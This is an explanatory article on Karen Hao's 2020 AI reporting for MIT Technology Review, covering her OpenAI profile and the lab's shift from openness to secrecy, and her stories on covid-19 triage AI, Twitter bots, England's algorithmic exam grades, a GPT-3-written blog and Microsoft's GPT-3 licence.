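# Karen Hao's AI reporting for MIT Technology Review in 2020

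## Karen Hao, OpenAI and the AI debate at the start of 2020

Karen Hao is an American journalist who in 2020 covered artificial intelligence (AI) for *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That year she published a profile of the laboratory OpenAI, stories on AI in the covid-19 pandemic, the legacy of colonialism in AI and the licensing of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and two articles on the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Her recurring subjects were how much AI laboratories disclose about their work, who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it, and whether researchers employed by a company can freely study its products.

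### The reporter and her magazine

Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT with a minor in energy studies, according to AAJA Studio, a directory of Asian American journalists. She worked as an application engineer at the first startup to spin out of X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and then as a reporter and data scientist at the business news site Quartz. She began reporting on AI in 2018, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Her MIT Technology Review staff biography, *Karen Hao*, gives her title as senior AI reporter and her beat as the technology's ethics and social impact. She also wrote *The Algorithm*, the magazine's newsletter on AI research. Her training allowed her to read technical papers herself, and one of her two December stories consists largely of her reading one. Engineers, executives and policy staff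 read the magazine, so a critical article there reached the people it was about.

AI laboratories got little general coverage at the time. The trade and business press reported their announcements, but reporters seldom spent days inside one. Hao told the journalist Carole Cadwalladr in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026) that OpenAI was "just serious enough for a profile" but not serious enough for the senior AI reporter, so the job went to her. If she remembers correctly, she did not yet hold the senior title when she took the assignment in 2019. Cadwalladr calls her the first reporter to get inside OpenAI. Scientific American's description of her as one of the few journalists to gain access is safer.

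### What the debate was about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. Nobody had built it in 2020, and researchers disagreed about whether it was possible. Hao reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020) that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them predicted it would take 15 years or less.

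OpenAI has used the term AGI in more than one sense. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it announced an investment from Microsoft a year later, OpenAI (2019) described a more ambitious system, one that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person. The choice of definition affects what OpenAI can sell, because it planned to license pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.

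A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. For example, OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which its engineers gathered by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had rated well. The model's only training task was to predict the next word from all the words before it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them.

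Web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a model that becomes good at predicting text also gains some skill at answering and summarising, without being trained for either. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 scored 70.7% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. GPT-2 also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

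OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2's code and weights (the trained parameters), so outsiders could run, alter and inspect the model. It offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send text to the model and get its output without seeing the code or weights. A company that runs an API can charge for use, watch for abuse and cut off customers. Researchers using the API can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect or copy it. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman, who was OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer at the time, described GPT-3 and its API as the company's first general-purpose system of immediate commercial use.

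Hao's stories had readers in two research communities. People in AI ethics worked in 2020 mainly on present harms, such as face recognition that fails more often on darker skin or hiring software that repeats past discrimination. People in AI safety worked mainly on the risks of much more capable future systems. OpenAI leaned towards the second group, and when it set up its for-profit company it described some of that group's typical worries: machines that pursue badly specified goals, malicious people who subvert working systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life (OpenAI, 2019).

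The division was never complete, since OpenAI also tested GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and used the findings in a "model card", a standard description of a model's uses and flaws. The format came from a paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell later co-led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru.

The two outlooks differ most over secrecy. People who fear what a powerful system could do in the wrong hands may think a laboratory is acting responsibly when it withholds a model. But this also stops people who want to test whether the model treats women or Muslims worse than others, so the same facts in one of Hao's articles could reassure some readers and alarm others.

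### OpenAI from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company co-chaired by the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. It aimed to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

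These promises are softer than the name OpenAI suggests, because they encourage researchers to publish but don't require it. The press release that Conn reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) on the day of the announcement also included a safety proviso, saying the founders wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". OpenAI was more exact on an early mission page, where it wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected in the long term to set up formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds. That is a usable test for whatever OpenAI later held back, but it is hard to apply because a decision can serve both safety and private benefit.

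The financial plan did not last long. OpenAI later said it realised early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that year during a lawsuit with Musk. It chose them to support its case, but they do record what its leaders thought at the time. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, explained that a big computer cluster used to let a company run more experiments than a university could, but not larger ones, so a university could still compete. Now, he said, hundreds of chips could work together on one experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle. In July he asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, with exponential growth in hardware spending each year after that, and guessed that AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware. That summer Musk and the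 other leaders agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. They then fell out, which OpenAI says was because Musk wanted majority ownership and full control. He left the board in February 2018.

The charter followed in the same year. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, typically meaning a better-than-even chance of success within two years, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings, found that in 2018 it also dropped a sentence about wanting to openly share its plans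 and capabilities. Anyone who read these documents closely in 2018 could tell that the lab would become less open.

OpenAI acted on that reason in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a version about 8% of the full size, withholding the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. In the same post it conceded that it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the work. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a larger version that month, one half the full size in August and the complete model in November. It gave selected research partners early access to the bigger versions.

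OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 after withholding it for nine months. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the half-size one 6.72 and the full one 6.91, so the last doubling in size made the text only slightly more convincing. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but this does not show that the delay prevented any, since other people had rebuilt GPT-2 in the meantime. One of them, the recent Brown University graduate Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than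 it slowed copying. Some researchers dismissed the affair, which made OpenAI famous, as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent.

On March 11, 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI created what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money, and moved most of its staff into it. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the original nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment takes effect only after the returns reach $1 billion. Below the cap, an investor's position is much like that in any startup, and some observers worried that OpenAI would become one.

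As safeguards, the nonprofit's board governed the company, only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and members with a stake could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also signed papers accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. How well these safeguards worked depended on the board. Three of its eight members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company, and a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that had invested in it. The arrangement lasted until October 28, 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders.

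In March 2019 OpenAI still said it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. By July its plan had changed. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The two companies would build supercomputing systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) put the exclusive computing partnership in the headline of its announcement. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Brockman told the magazine that the deal did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy, since the lab had "the option but not the obligation to license any given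 technology".

He was right that OpenAI could refuse to license a particular model. But it would find it much harder to refuse licences in general, because it now planned to use them to pay for computing power, and one company supplied that power. The deal also made the old test of private benefit harder to pass. A laboratory cannot easily sell access to a model it has given away, so from July 2019 OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its models private, as well as the safety reason it had given for GPT-2. It still released the full GPT-2 that November.

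### The stories of 2020

Hao was not the magazine's only AI writer. Her colleague Will Douglas Heaven wrote several of its best-known AI stories of the year, including its July article on what GPT-3 could and could not do. The main stories under Hao's name are these:

- February: the profile of OpenAI, in which she reported a gap between the lab's public ideals and its conduct in private. It came out in the week of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), an article about it dated February 18.
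- April: a story in which Hao described the pandemic as a gateway for AI in health care, with hospitals turning to automated tools to sort covid-19 patients. The medical site behind AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage covid-19 patients* (2020) reposted it on April 24.
- July: an article on "decolonial AI", the proposal to study and undo the colonial patterns of power that survive in the technology.
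- September: a report on the exclusive licence to GPT-3 that OpenAI granted to Microsoft.
- December: two articles on Gebru's exit from Google, the first on the research paper behind the dispute and the second an interview with Gebru.

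## The February 2020 profile of OpenAI and its claim of lost openness

MIT Technology Review published Hao's profile of OpenAI on February 17, 2020. Hao wrote that OpenAI was famous mainly for its mission, which was to be the first to create AGI so that it could make the technology safe and spread the benefits evenly. She charged that the lab's private conduct did not match its public statements, and that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

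### How Hao reported the story

Hao arrived at OpenAI's San Francisco office in early August 2019, two weeks after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Greg Brockman told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. She spent three days there and held nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. She also obtained leaked internal documents.

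OpenAI controlled the visit closely. In an interview in May 2026, Hao recalled that staff chaperoned her everywhere and kept her off certain floors and out of certain meetings. A security guard was given her photograph and told to look out for her in case she came without approval. On Slack, someone warned employees not to talk to her beyond "sanctioned conversations". She gives much the same account in *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*, an excerpt from her book *Empire of AI* that MIT Technology Review published in May 2025.

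Chaperones and a watchful guard are ordinary precautions when a reporter visits a technology company, and at most companies they would prove little. Hao found them odd at OpenAI because the researchers seemed nervous about saying something forbidden, in a lab founded on the premise that it would share its work. But she gave these details years later, after writing a book hostile to the company. What she learned after the visit may have influenced her memory that something seemed wrong "right off the bat".

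The profile relies heavily on unnamed sources, many of whom insisted on anonymity because OpenAI had not authorised them to speak or because they feared retaliation. Those are good reasons, but readers cannot tell how many of the three dozen interviewees made any given complaint, or whether unhappy employees were more willing to talk than contented ones. The leaked documents are better evidence, because Sam Altman in effect confirmed they were real when he complained to his staff about the leak.

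### The argument and its evidence

Hao's argument has three premises: OpenAI professed openness, it practised secrecy, and competition and money caused the change.

For the first, Hao could point to the 2015 founding announcement and to the charter, which employees treated with something like reverence. According to the passages that The Next Web quoted, Brockman recited it "like scripture", and OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. The pay rule complicates a charge of hypocrisy, because executives who thought the charter was only decoration would be unlikely to base salaries on it. But employees whose raises depend on loyalty to the charter also have a reason not to ask whether the company still follows it.

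In the annual staff vote, half the lab expected AGI within 15 years, which helps explain the fervour. People who expect AGI that soon will worry more about who builds it first and about what they reveal by publishing. The vote is a poor forecast, though, since Hao reported that most of the staff saw it as a fun way to bond and that their estimates differed widely.

Hao reported that OpenAI had become preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its employees. DeepLearning.AI, an education company with a newsletter on AI, summarised the evidence in *OpenAI Under Fire* (2020). In 2016 OpenAI had given everyone full access to Gym, its software for training programs by trial and error. More recently it had kept quiet about some projects, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. Critics also accused it of overstating its results.

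Hao's most striking example was a project that OpenAI had not announced publicly. Her sources described an AI system trained on images, text and other data with massive computing power, and called it the culmination of the lab's previous four years of research. A small team had begun the work, and OpenAI expected other teams to join later. Interns were not allowed to attend the company meeting where OpenAI announced the project. People familiar with the plan said OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising way to reach AGI.

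The third premise depends on OpenAI's technical strategy. Some researchers thought that the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only needed to be scaled up and assembled, while others thought an entirely new approach was necessary. Hao wrote that most researchers fell somewhere in between, but OpenAI sided almost entirely with the first group. Most of its breakthroughs came from putting far more computing power into techniques that other labs had invented. This made money the limiting resource. It also gave OpenAI a motive for secrecy, because a richer rival could repeat the work once it learned which technique was worth scaling.

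Hao also reported that OpenAI's staff was not diverse, although its research director, Dario Amodei, wanted "variation and diversity" in safety research. When she asked how the lab would bring in ethics and other outside perspectives, Brockman doubted that it could "bake in everything you might possibly need" from the beginning. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* (2020) took this to mean that he saw ethics as an extra to add later. He may have meant only that nobody can list every requirement in advance, which is true, but he did not tell her when the other perspectives would come in or who would choose them. This problem bears on OpenAI's claim to act for humanity more than on its openness, because a lab can publish everything and still have it.

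### What OpenAI had promised

The first premise is weaker than OpenAI's name makes it seem. The management scholars Legenvre and Autio argue that the founders never meant OpenAI to be a purely open-source group, and that they mainly wanted to keep a few large companies from controlling AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. A fair reply is that most people know the name but have never read the charter.

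The emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk are more important evidence. In January 2016, less than a month after the founding announcement, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup".

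When OpenAI quoted this email in the body of its post, it replaced the end of the sentence with an ellipsis. The full email, further down the same page, continues with a remark that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers who wanted to publish, so openness helped it hire.

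The email weakens Hao's claim that money eroded OpenAI's ideal of sharing all research, because within weeks of announcing that ideal, a founder already planned to abandon it. But the email supports her claim that OpenAI's public and private positions differed, and shows that the gap was older than she knew. The public did not see the email for eight years, and in the meantime OpenAI enjoyed the goodwill that its name and founding announcement brought.

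The same post gives an early example of concern for OpenAI's image. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI meant the story to embarrass Musk, but the gap between the $1 billion figure and the amount raised is embarrassing for OpenAI too.

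### Whether secrecy can serve safety

Sutskever's email also gave a safety argument. He was responding to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that considers a future in which AI improves very suddenly. Sutskever reasoned that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one first. Hoffman made a related objection in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that OpenAI's early practice of sharing its results made it easier for new competitors to appear, and that some of them might care less about safety than Google's DeepMind did.

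Brockman defended the decision on GPT-2 in similar terms. He told Tech Brew in December 2020 that powerful systems have harmful uses as well as good ones, and that "there's no undo button for open source". He is right, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

This argument could even apply to the secret project. If OpenAI's leaders were right that training on images and text together was the best route to AGI, rivals would have benefited just from learning of that choice, which Hao's article made public. Someone who fears a race between laboratories could reasonably wish she had left the passage out, while someone who thinks the public should know what a self-appointed guardian of humanity is building would call it the most valuable passage in the piece. The second view is more persuasive because she described only the general direction of the research,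 not the method, and several labs were already combining images with text.

The safety argument, though, applies only to weights, code and perhaps research plans. It doesn't justify keeping employees from telling a reporter that they dislike the company's direction. A much stronger example than anything in the profile dates from 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quoted, reported that OpenAI made departing employees agree never to criticise it or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. These terms protected OpenAI's reputation, not public safety, since a former employee's opinion would not help anyone build a dangerous machine. OpenAI dropped them after Piper exposed them.

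### Cause or sequence

Emails from OpenAI's leaders in 2017 confirm Hao's claim that the need for money changed the organization's structure. Musk wrote in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Her evidence that money caused the secrecy is weaker. Sutskever proposed becoming less open in January 2016, a year before the leaders realised how much computing power they would need. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it created the capped-profit company and five months before Microsoft invested. Possibly the leaders had known since 2017 that they would need investors and became more guarded in anticipation, but the profile shows only that the lab became more secretive in the same years as it became more commercial. We can't test whether OpenAI would have released GPT-2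 at once if it had had a rich donor in place of Microsoft.

Competition is a more likely explanation than money for OpenAI's declining openness. The recruitment clause in Sutskever's email shows that competition affected the lab's publishing policy from the beginning, though at first it favored openness. While OpenAI was new and needed to attract researchers from Google, sharing helped it compete. Once it had results that others might copy, sharing risked helping its competitors. On this account, OpenAI followed its interest in both periods more than it lost an ideal under pressure, and safety gave it a sincere reason to share less when it would have had commercial grounds to do so anyway.

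### Reactions to the profile

Musk responded in three tweets that OpenAI should be more open, that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high", and that governments should regulate organisations developing advanced AI, including Tesla. The attack on Amodei was strange because the article was fairly kind to him, as Inverse noticed. Amodei left at the end of that year and co-founded the rival lab Anthropic. Musk's support drew attention to Hao's criticism, but he was poorly placed to make it because he had agreed to less openness in 2016, which few readers in 2020 could have known.

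Hao later obtained Altman's email to OpenAI's staff and quoted it in the 2025 excerpt. Altman thought the article was clearly bad for the company, but not catastrophic. He accepted as "a fair criticism" its finding of a disconnect between how people perceived OpenAI and what it was really like. By Hao's account, he proposed to fix this by changing OpenAI's public message, not its practices. He told the staff it was good that OpenAI had learned to adapt, and suggested presenting its upcoming API as a strategy for openness and sharing benefits. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue.

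So Altman and Hao agreed on the main fact but disagreed about whether it called for a change in conduct. Altman ranked the leak as the biggest problem, which fits Hao's description of a company preoccupied with secrecy. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years, according to The Nation (2025). When she was working on her book, OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at the headquarters and later withdrew the invitation. Hao told Big Think that Altman had alluded to the book in a post just before it came out, but that OpenAI itself had not responded to it.

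Some people who worried about AI risk disliked the article. On a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a poster asked for responses to it in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* (2020). One reply cited Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers and a past critic of OpenAI, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit", meaning it revealed nothing to justify the tone. Another commenter advised people not to trust Hao in future.

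Kambhampati had a point, since the profile describes no fraud, dangerous accident or broken law, and a reader who already knew about the charter, GPT-2 and Microsoft would have found most of the story familiar. But the secret project and the internal documents were new, and it is legitimate to report that a company's conduct doesn't match its statements, even when the conduct is legal.

The best comment in the thread came from someone who agreed that the tone was harsher than the content but defended two of the criticisms. The first was that a lab that calls itself OpenAI will lead people to expect openness, whatever its charter says. The second was that its publicity claimed more than its results supported. For example, its announcement of the Microsoft deal described a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", without a "might" or a "we hope". Someone else replied that critics had made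 the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars, which is true, but none of those companies had promised to put humanity before its investors.

### The secret project and the forecasters

People trying to predict the course of AI also read the profile for clues to what OpenAI would do next. When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, one participant in an online discussion quoted Hao's passage on the secret project. GPT-3 had learned only from text, and he expected a system that also learned from images to be much more efficient. He therefore saw GPT-3 as a beginning, while many readers were asking whether such models had reached their limit.

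Eight weeks after the profile appeared, Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* on Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities for future events. The title almost certainly refers to Hao's passage. The median date among the 90 forecasters was June 11, 2021, and half of their combined probability fell between March 26 and September 12 of that year. In May 2022 Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", so it did not count any forecast as right or wrong.

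Hao's sources gave no public name for the project and no feature by which an outsider could recognise it. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text. GPT-4, released in March 2023, accepts images as well as text (Kahn, 2023). Any of these could descend from the project, and OpenAI has not confirmed which, if any, does. Hao's sources were right about the direction, since the leading models of the following years all learned from images and text together.

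### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 ended the capped-profit arrangement that Hao had described but kept the nonprofit. Under the terms that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares, which it can choose to give up. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and publish the charter.

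This is mixed evidence for Hao's thesis. A document that executives once recited is now part of an agreement with a state, which gives it more protection than it had in 2020. But publishing the charter does not make OpenAI's research public, and the nonprofit's formal control may mean little in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed the results in September 2026. It credited the nonprofit with some progress, perhaps slow, on its charitable work, and saw early signs that the nonprofit was supervising the company too little. The campaign is not neutral, but it does assess charitable work and supervision separately.

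Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to a three-week trial in California in spring 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, and the evidence is more useful on that question. Hao said in the May 2026 interview that she felt vindicated, and that it was good to see so much of what she had discovered laid out in court.

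Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Brockman's testimony about a program that OpenAI built to play the video game Dota. It started on 16 processor cores. Every week the team doubled the cores and the program became twice as good. They kept expecting the improvement to stop, but "it never did". OpenAI also decided not to open-source that technology. The testimony supports the first steps of Hao's explanation, from a belief in scale to a need for enormous sums of money.

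The trial also raised personal wealth as a motive, which the profile had said little about. In his private diary, which the lawsuit made public, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the charity. Brockman answered that the nonprofit held more than $150 billion of OpenAI's equity, which he and his colleagues had built up since Musk left. The founders became very rich from a project they had presented as free of financial obligations, and the nonprofit came to own far more than donors had given it, but neither fact explains why OpenAI stopped publishing its methods.

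Hao still describes a lab that changed. According to the May 2026 interview, insiders told her that OpenAI began by trying many ideas to see what worked, and that Altman's determination to reach AGI before everyone else, including Google and China, transformed it. This account attributes the change more to competition than to money, which fits the evidence better. Sutskever's email still complicates it, because he was already planning to stop sharing the science when OpenAI was less than a month old.

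## Who gains from AI and who bears its costs

OpenAI's mission was to spread the benefits of a technology that nobody had yet built. Most of Hao's other stories in 2020 were about systems that people already used, so she could ask who was better or worse off because of them.

### Hospitals, Twitter and exam grades

Hao's April story is about triage, or deciding which patients need attention first. The copy on AIS Channel opens with Rizwan Malik, lead radiologist at the Royal Bolton Hospital in the north of England. Patients there often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their x-rays. In September 2019 Malik designed a cautious trial of qXR, a program from the Mumbai company Qure.ai that reads chest x-rays. For six months it would give a second opinion on every chest x-ray his trainees handled, and he would keep it only if it consistently agreed with him. Hospital and health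 service committees took four months to approve the plan.

The pandemic sped up the adoption of AI. The BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19* reports that the hospital had been running AI automatically on every chest x-ray it took for about a week. Malik estimated that the system had already analysed x-rays from more than 100 patients. The developers had trained it on over 2.5 million x-rays, but only around 500 came from confirmed covid-19 cases.

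Hao thought this speed could get promising tools to doctors sooner, but that unvetted ones might slip past regulators and harm patients. One of her interviewees said hospitals were also preparing for staff shortages, because doctors and nurses often leave after a traumatic event.

Qure.ai published its own test results in *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19*, which gives the program's sensitivity as 0.912 and its specificity as 0.775. This means qXR flagged about 91% of the covid-19 x-rays and cleared about 78% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had covid-19, the program would flag 91 of them and miss nine, but it would also flag about 200 of the 900 who didn't have it, so fewer than a third of the flagged patients would be infected. That may be good enough for deciding whom to test first when tests are scarce, which is one of the uses Qure.ai proposed, but it would be a poor way to make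 a diagnosis. The World Health Organization had no standard for such a tool, so Qure.ai compared its figures with the minimum for tuberculosis screening, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

Later research supported Hao's warning. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies of machine learning systems designed to detect covid-19 from chest scans or predict how ill a patient would become. They found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their quality checks. They judged that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. Some teams had used x-rays of children aged one to five as their examples of patients without covid-19, so a program could do well on the data by learning to tell children from adults.

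Roberts and colleagues assessed research papers, not commercial products used in hospitals, so their review doesn't show that qXR failed in Bolton. But it shows that in 2020 a good published score was weak evidence that a model would work in practice. Hospitals adopted AI anyway, and researchers later counted 66 applications in clinical use against covid-19, most of them in the United States, other rich countries or China. The patients in those hospitals stood to gain most from a shorter wait, and they also bore the risk of a wrong reading.

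When AI takes over paid work, employers benefit at workers' expense. In May, Hao wrote about call centres that turned to chatbots when the pandemic emptied their offices, saving employers money on work that people had been paid to do. Communications of the ACM has since reported one person's forecast that AI will replace 80% of contact-centre staff, within a year or two for email and chat and in three to five years for telephone calls.

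Hao's May 21 story about Twitter has held up less well. She reported that nearly half of the accounts pushing to "reopen America" by ending the lockdowns might be bots (accounts run by software). The finding came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had collected more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus since January. They also said that 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters were bots, according to a university statement quoted by PoliticusUSA (2020).

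The headline figure is unclear. Michigan Public (2020) reported that nearly half of the accounts discussing the virus were probably bots, and then that bot-like accounts had sent about 45% of the tweets. These claims differ because a small number of very active accounts can send half of all tweets. The researchers gave separate figures for people who wanted to end the lockdowns, attributing 66% of the tweets to accounts that were possibly humans with software assistance and 34% to definite bots. These add up to 100%, which leaves no tweets from people typing for themselves. Either the researchers' categories were extremely broad or the figures covered only accounts they already suspected.

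The researchers' method was also prone to mistakes. They looked for accounts that tweeted faster than a person could, seemed to jump between countries, or posted the same text and hashtags as others. But campaigners also copy and paste slogans, and some people tweet all day. Twitter's own staff objected to this kind of research in the same week, arguing that outsiders see only public information and mistake ordinary users for bots. The researchers did not know who was behind the accounts. Hao's "may be" was a sensible hedge, but the number was still unreliable, and reporting it did some harm. People who had lost their income in the lockdown had a real interest in ending it, and the story gave their opponents a reason to dismiss them as bots.

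Britain's exam grades are a much clearer case. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, calculated grades with a statistical model. Nearly 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to MIT Technology Review's *The UK exam debacle reminds us that algorithms can't fix broken systems* (2020), and some risked losing their university places. The model harmed working-class and disadvantaged students most and inflated private school students' grades. On August 16, hundreds of protesters chanted "Fuck the algorithm" outside the education department in London. The next day, the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' predictions, Axios (2020) reported.

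Teachers ranked their students, the model used the school's past results to calculate how many of each grade to award, and Ofqual assigned those grades from the top of the ranking down. A brilliant student at a school with weak results could therefore miss a top grade because nobody there had earned one before. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* describes a school where no student had failed in three years but where the model could still predict failures. The school had to fail someone even if the predicted share was less than one student, such as a 2% failure rate in a class of 25, which is half a student.

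Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams. Because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for that year, it ranked students by their actual marks. That amounted to assuming that teachers would rank every student correctly, so the test could not show how much harm their mistakes would do.

The magazine's headline blames the system around the algorithm. openDemocracy's *The problem isn't the algorithm. It's the class system* also does, and attributes the injustice to the decision to match each school's results to its previous three years. This is mostly right, because any method that met that goal would have held back good students at weak schools. But rounding a fraction of a failing student up to a whole one was a technical choice, which a careful statistician could have avoided without any reform of British education.

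### A student's blog and Microsoft's licence

Hao (2020), in *A college kid's fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands*, reported that Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write a blog under a false name. He gave the model a headline and an introduction, had it produce several complete versions, and pasted one in unchanged. His first post reached number one on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr told Hao that it was "super easy, actually, which was the scary part". He said that going from the idea to a viral post took "maybe a couple of hours".

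Porr made the task easier for GPT-3 than Hao's headline suggests. According to Input's *AI is finally coming for my job*, he stuck to self-help and productivity because GPT-3 was bad at logic. He also wrote the titles and introductions, added photographs and promoted the posts. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) complained that many stories about GPT-3 misrepresented what it could do. That is a fair criticism of Hao's headline, since visiting a blog is not the same as being fooled by it, and nobody knows how many visitors read closely or cared who the author was. But a spammer can use a model that reasons badly, because he only needs cheap text that some people will click on. Porr had shown that one student could produce such text in an afternoon.

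OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API and approved users one by one, partly to prevent abuse. Porr got around this by finding a PhD student who already had access. His experiment was harmless, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

Microsoft announced on September 22 that it had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3, which gave it much more than API access. Hao reported on the licence the next day in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020). Some news feeds credit the article to Niall Firth, an editor at the magazine, but it appeared under Hao's name.

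OpenAI's chosen users kept their API access, but Microsoft would have exclusive access to the underlying code, so only Microsoft could alter the model, build it into other software or adapt it to new purposes.

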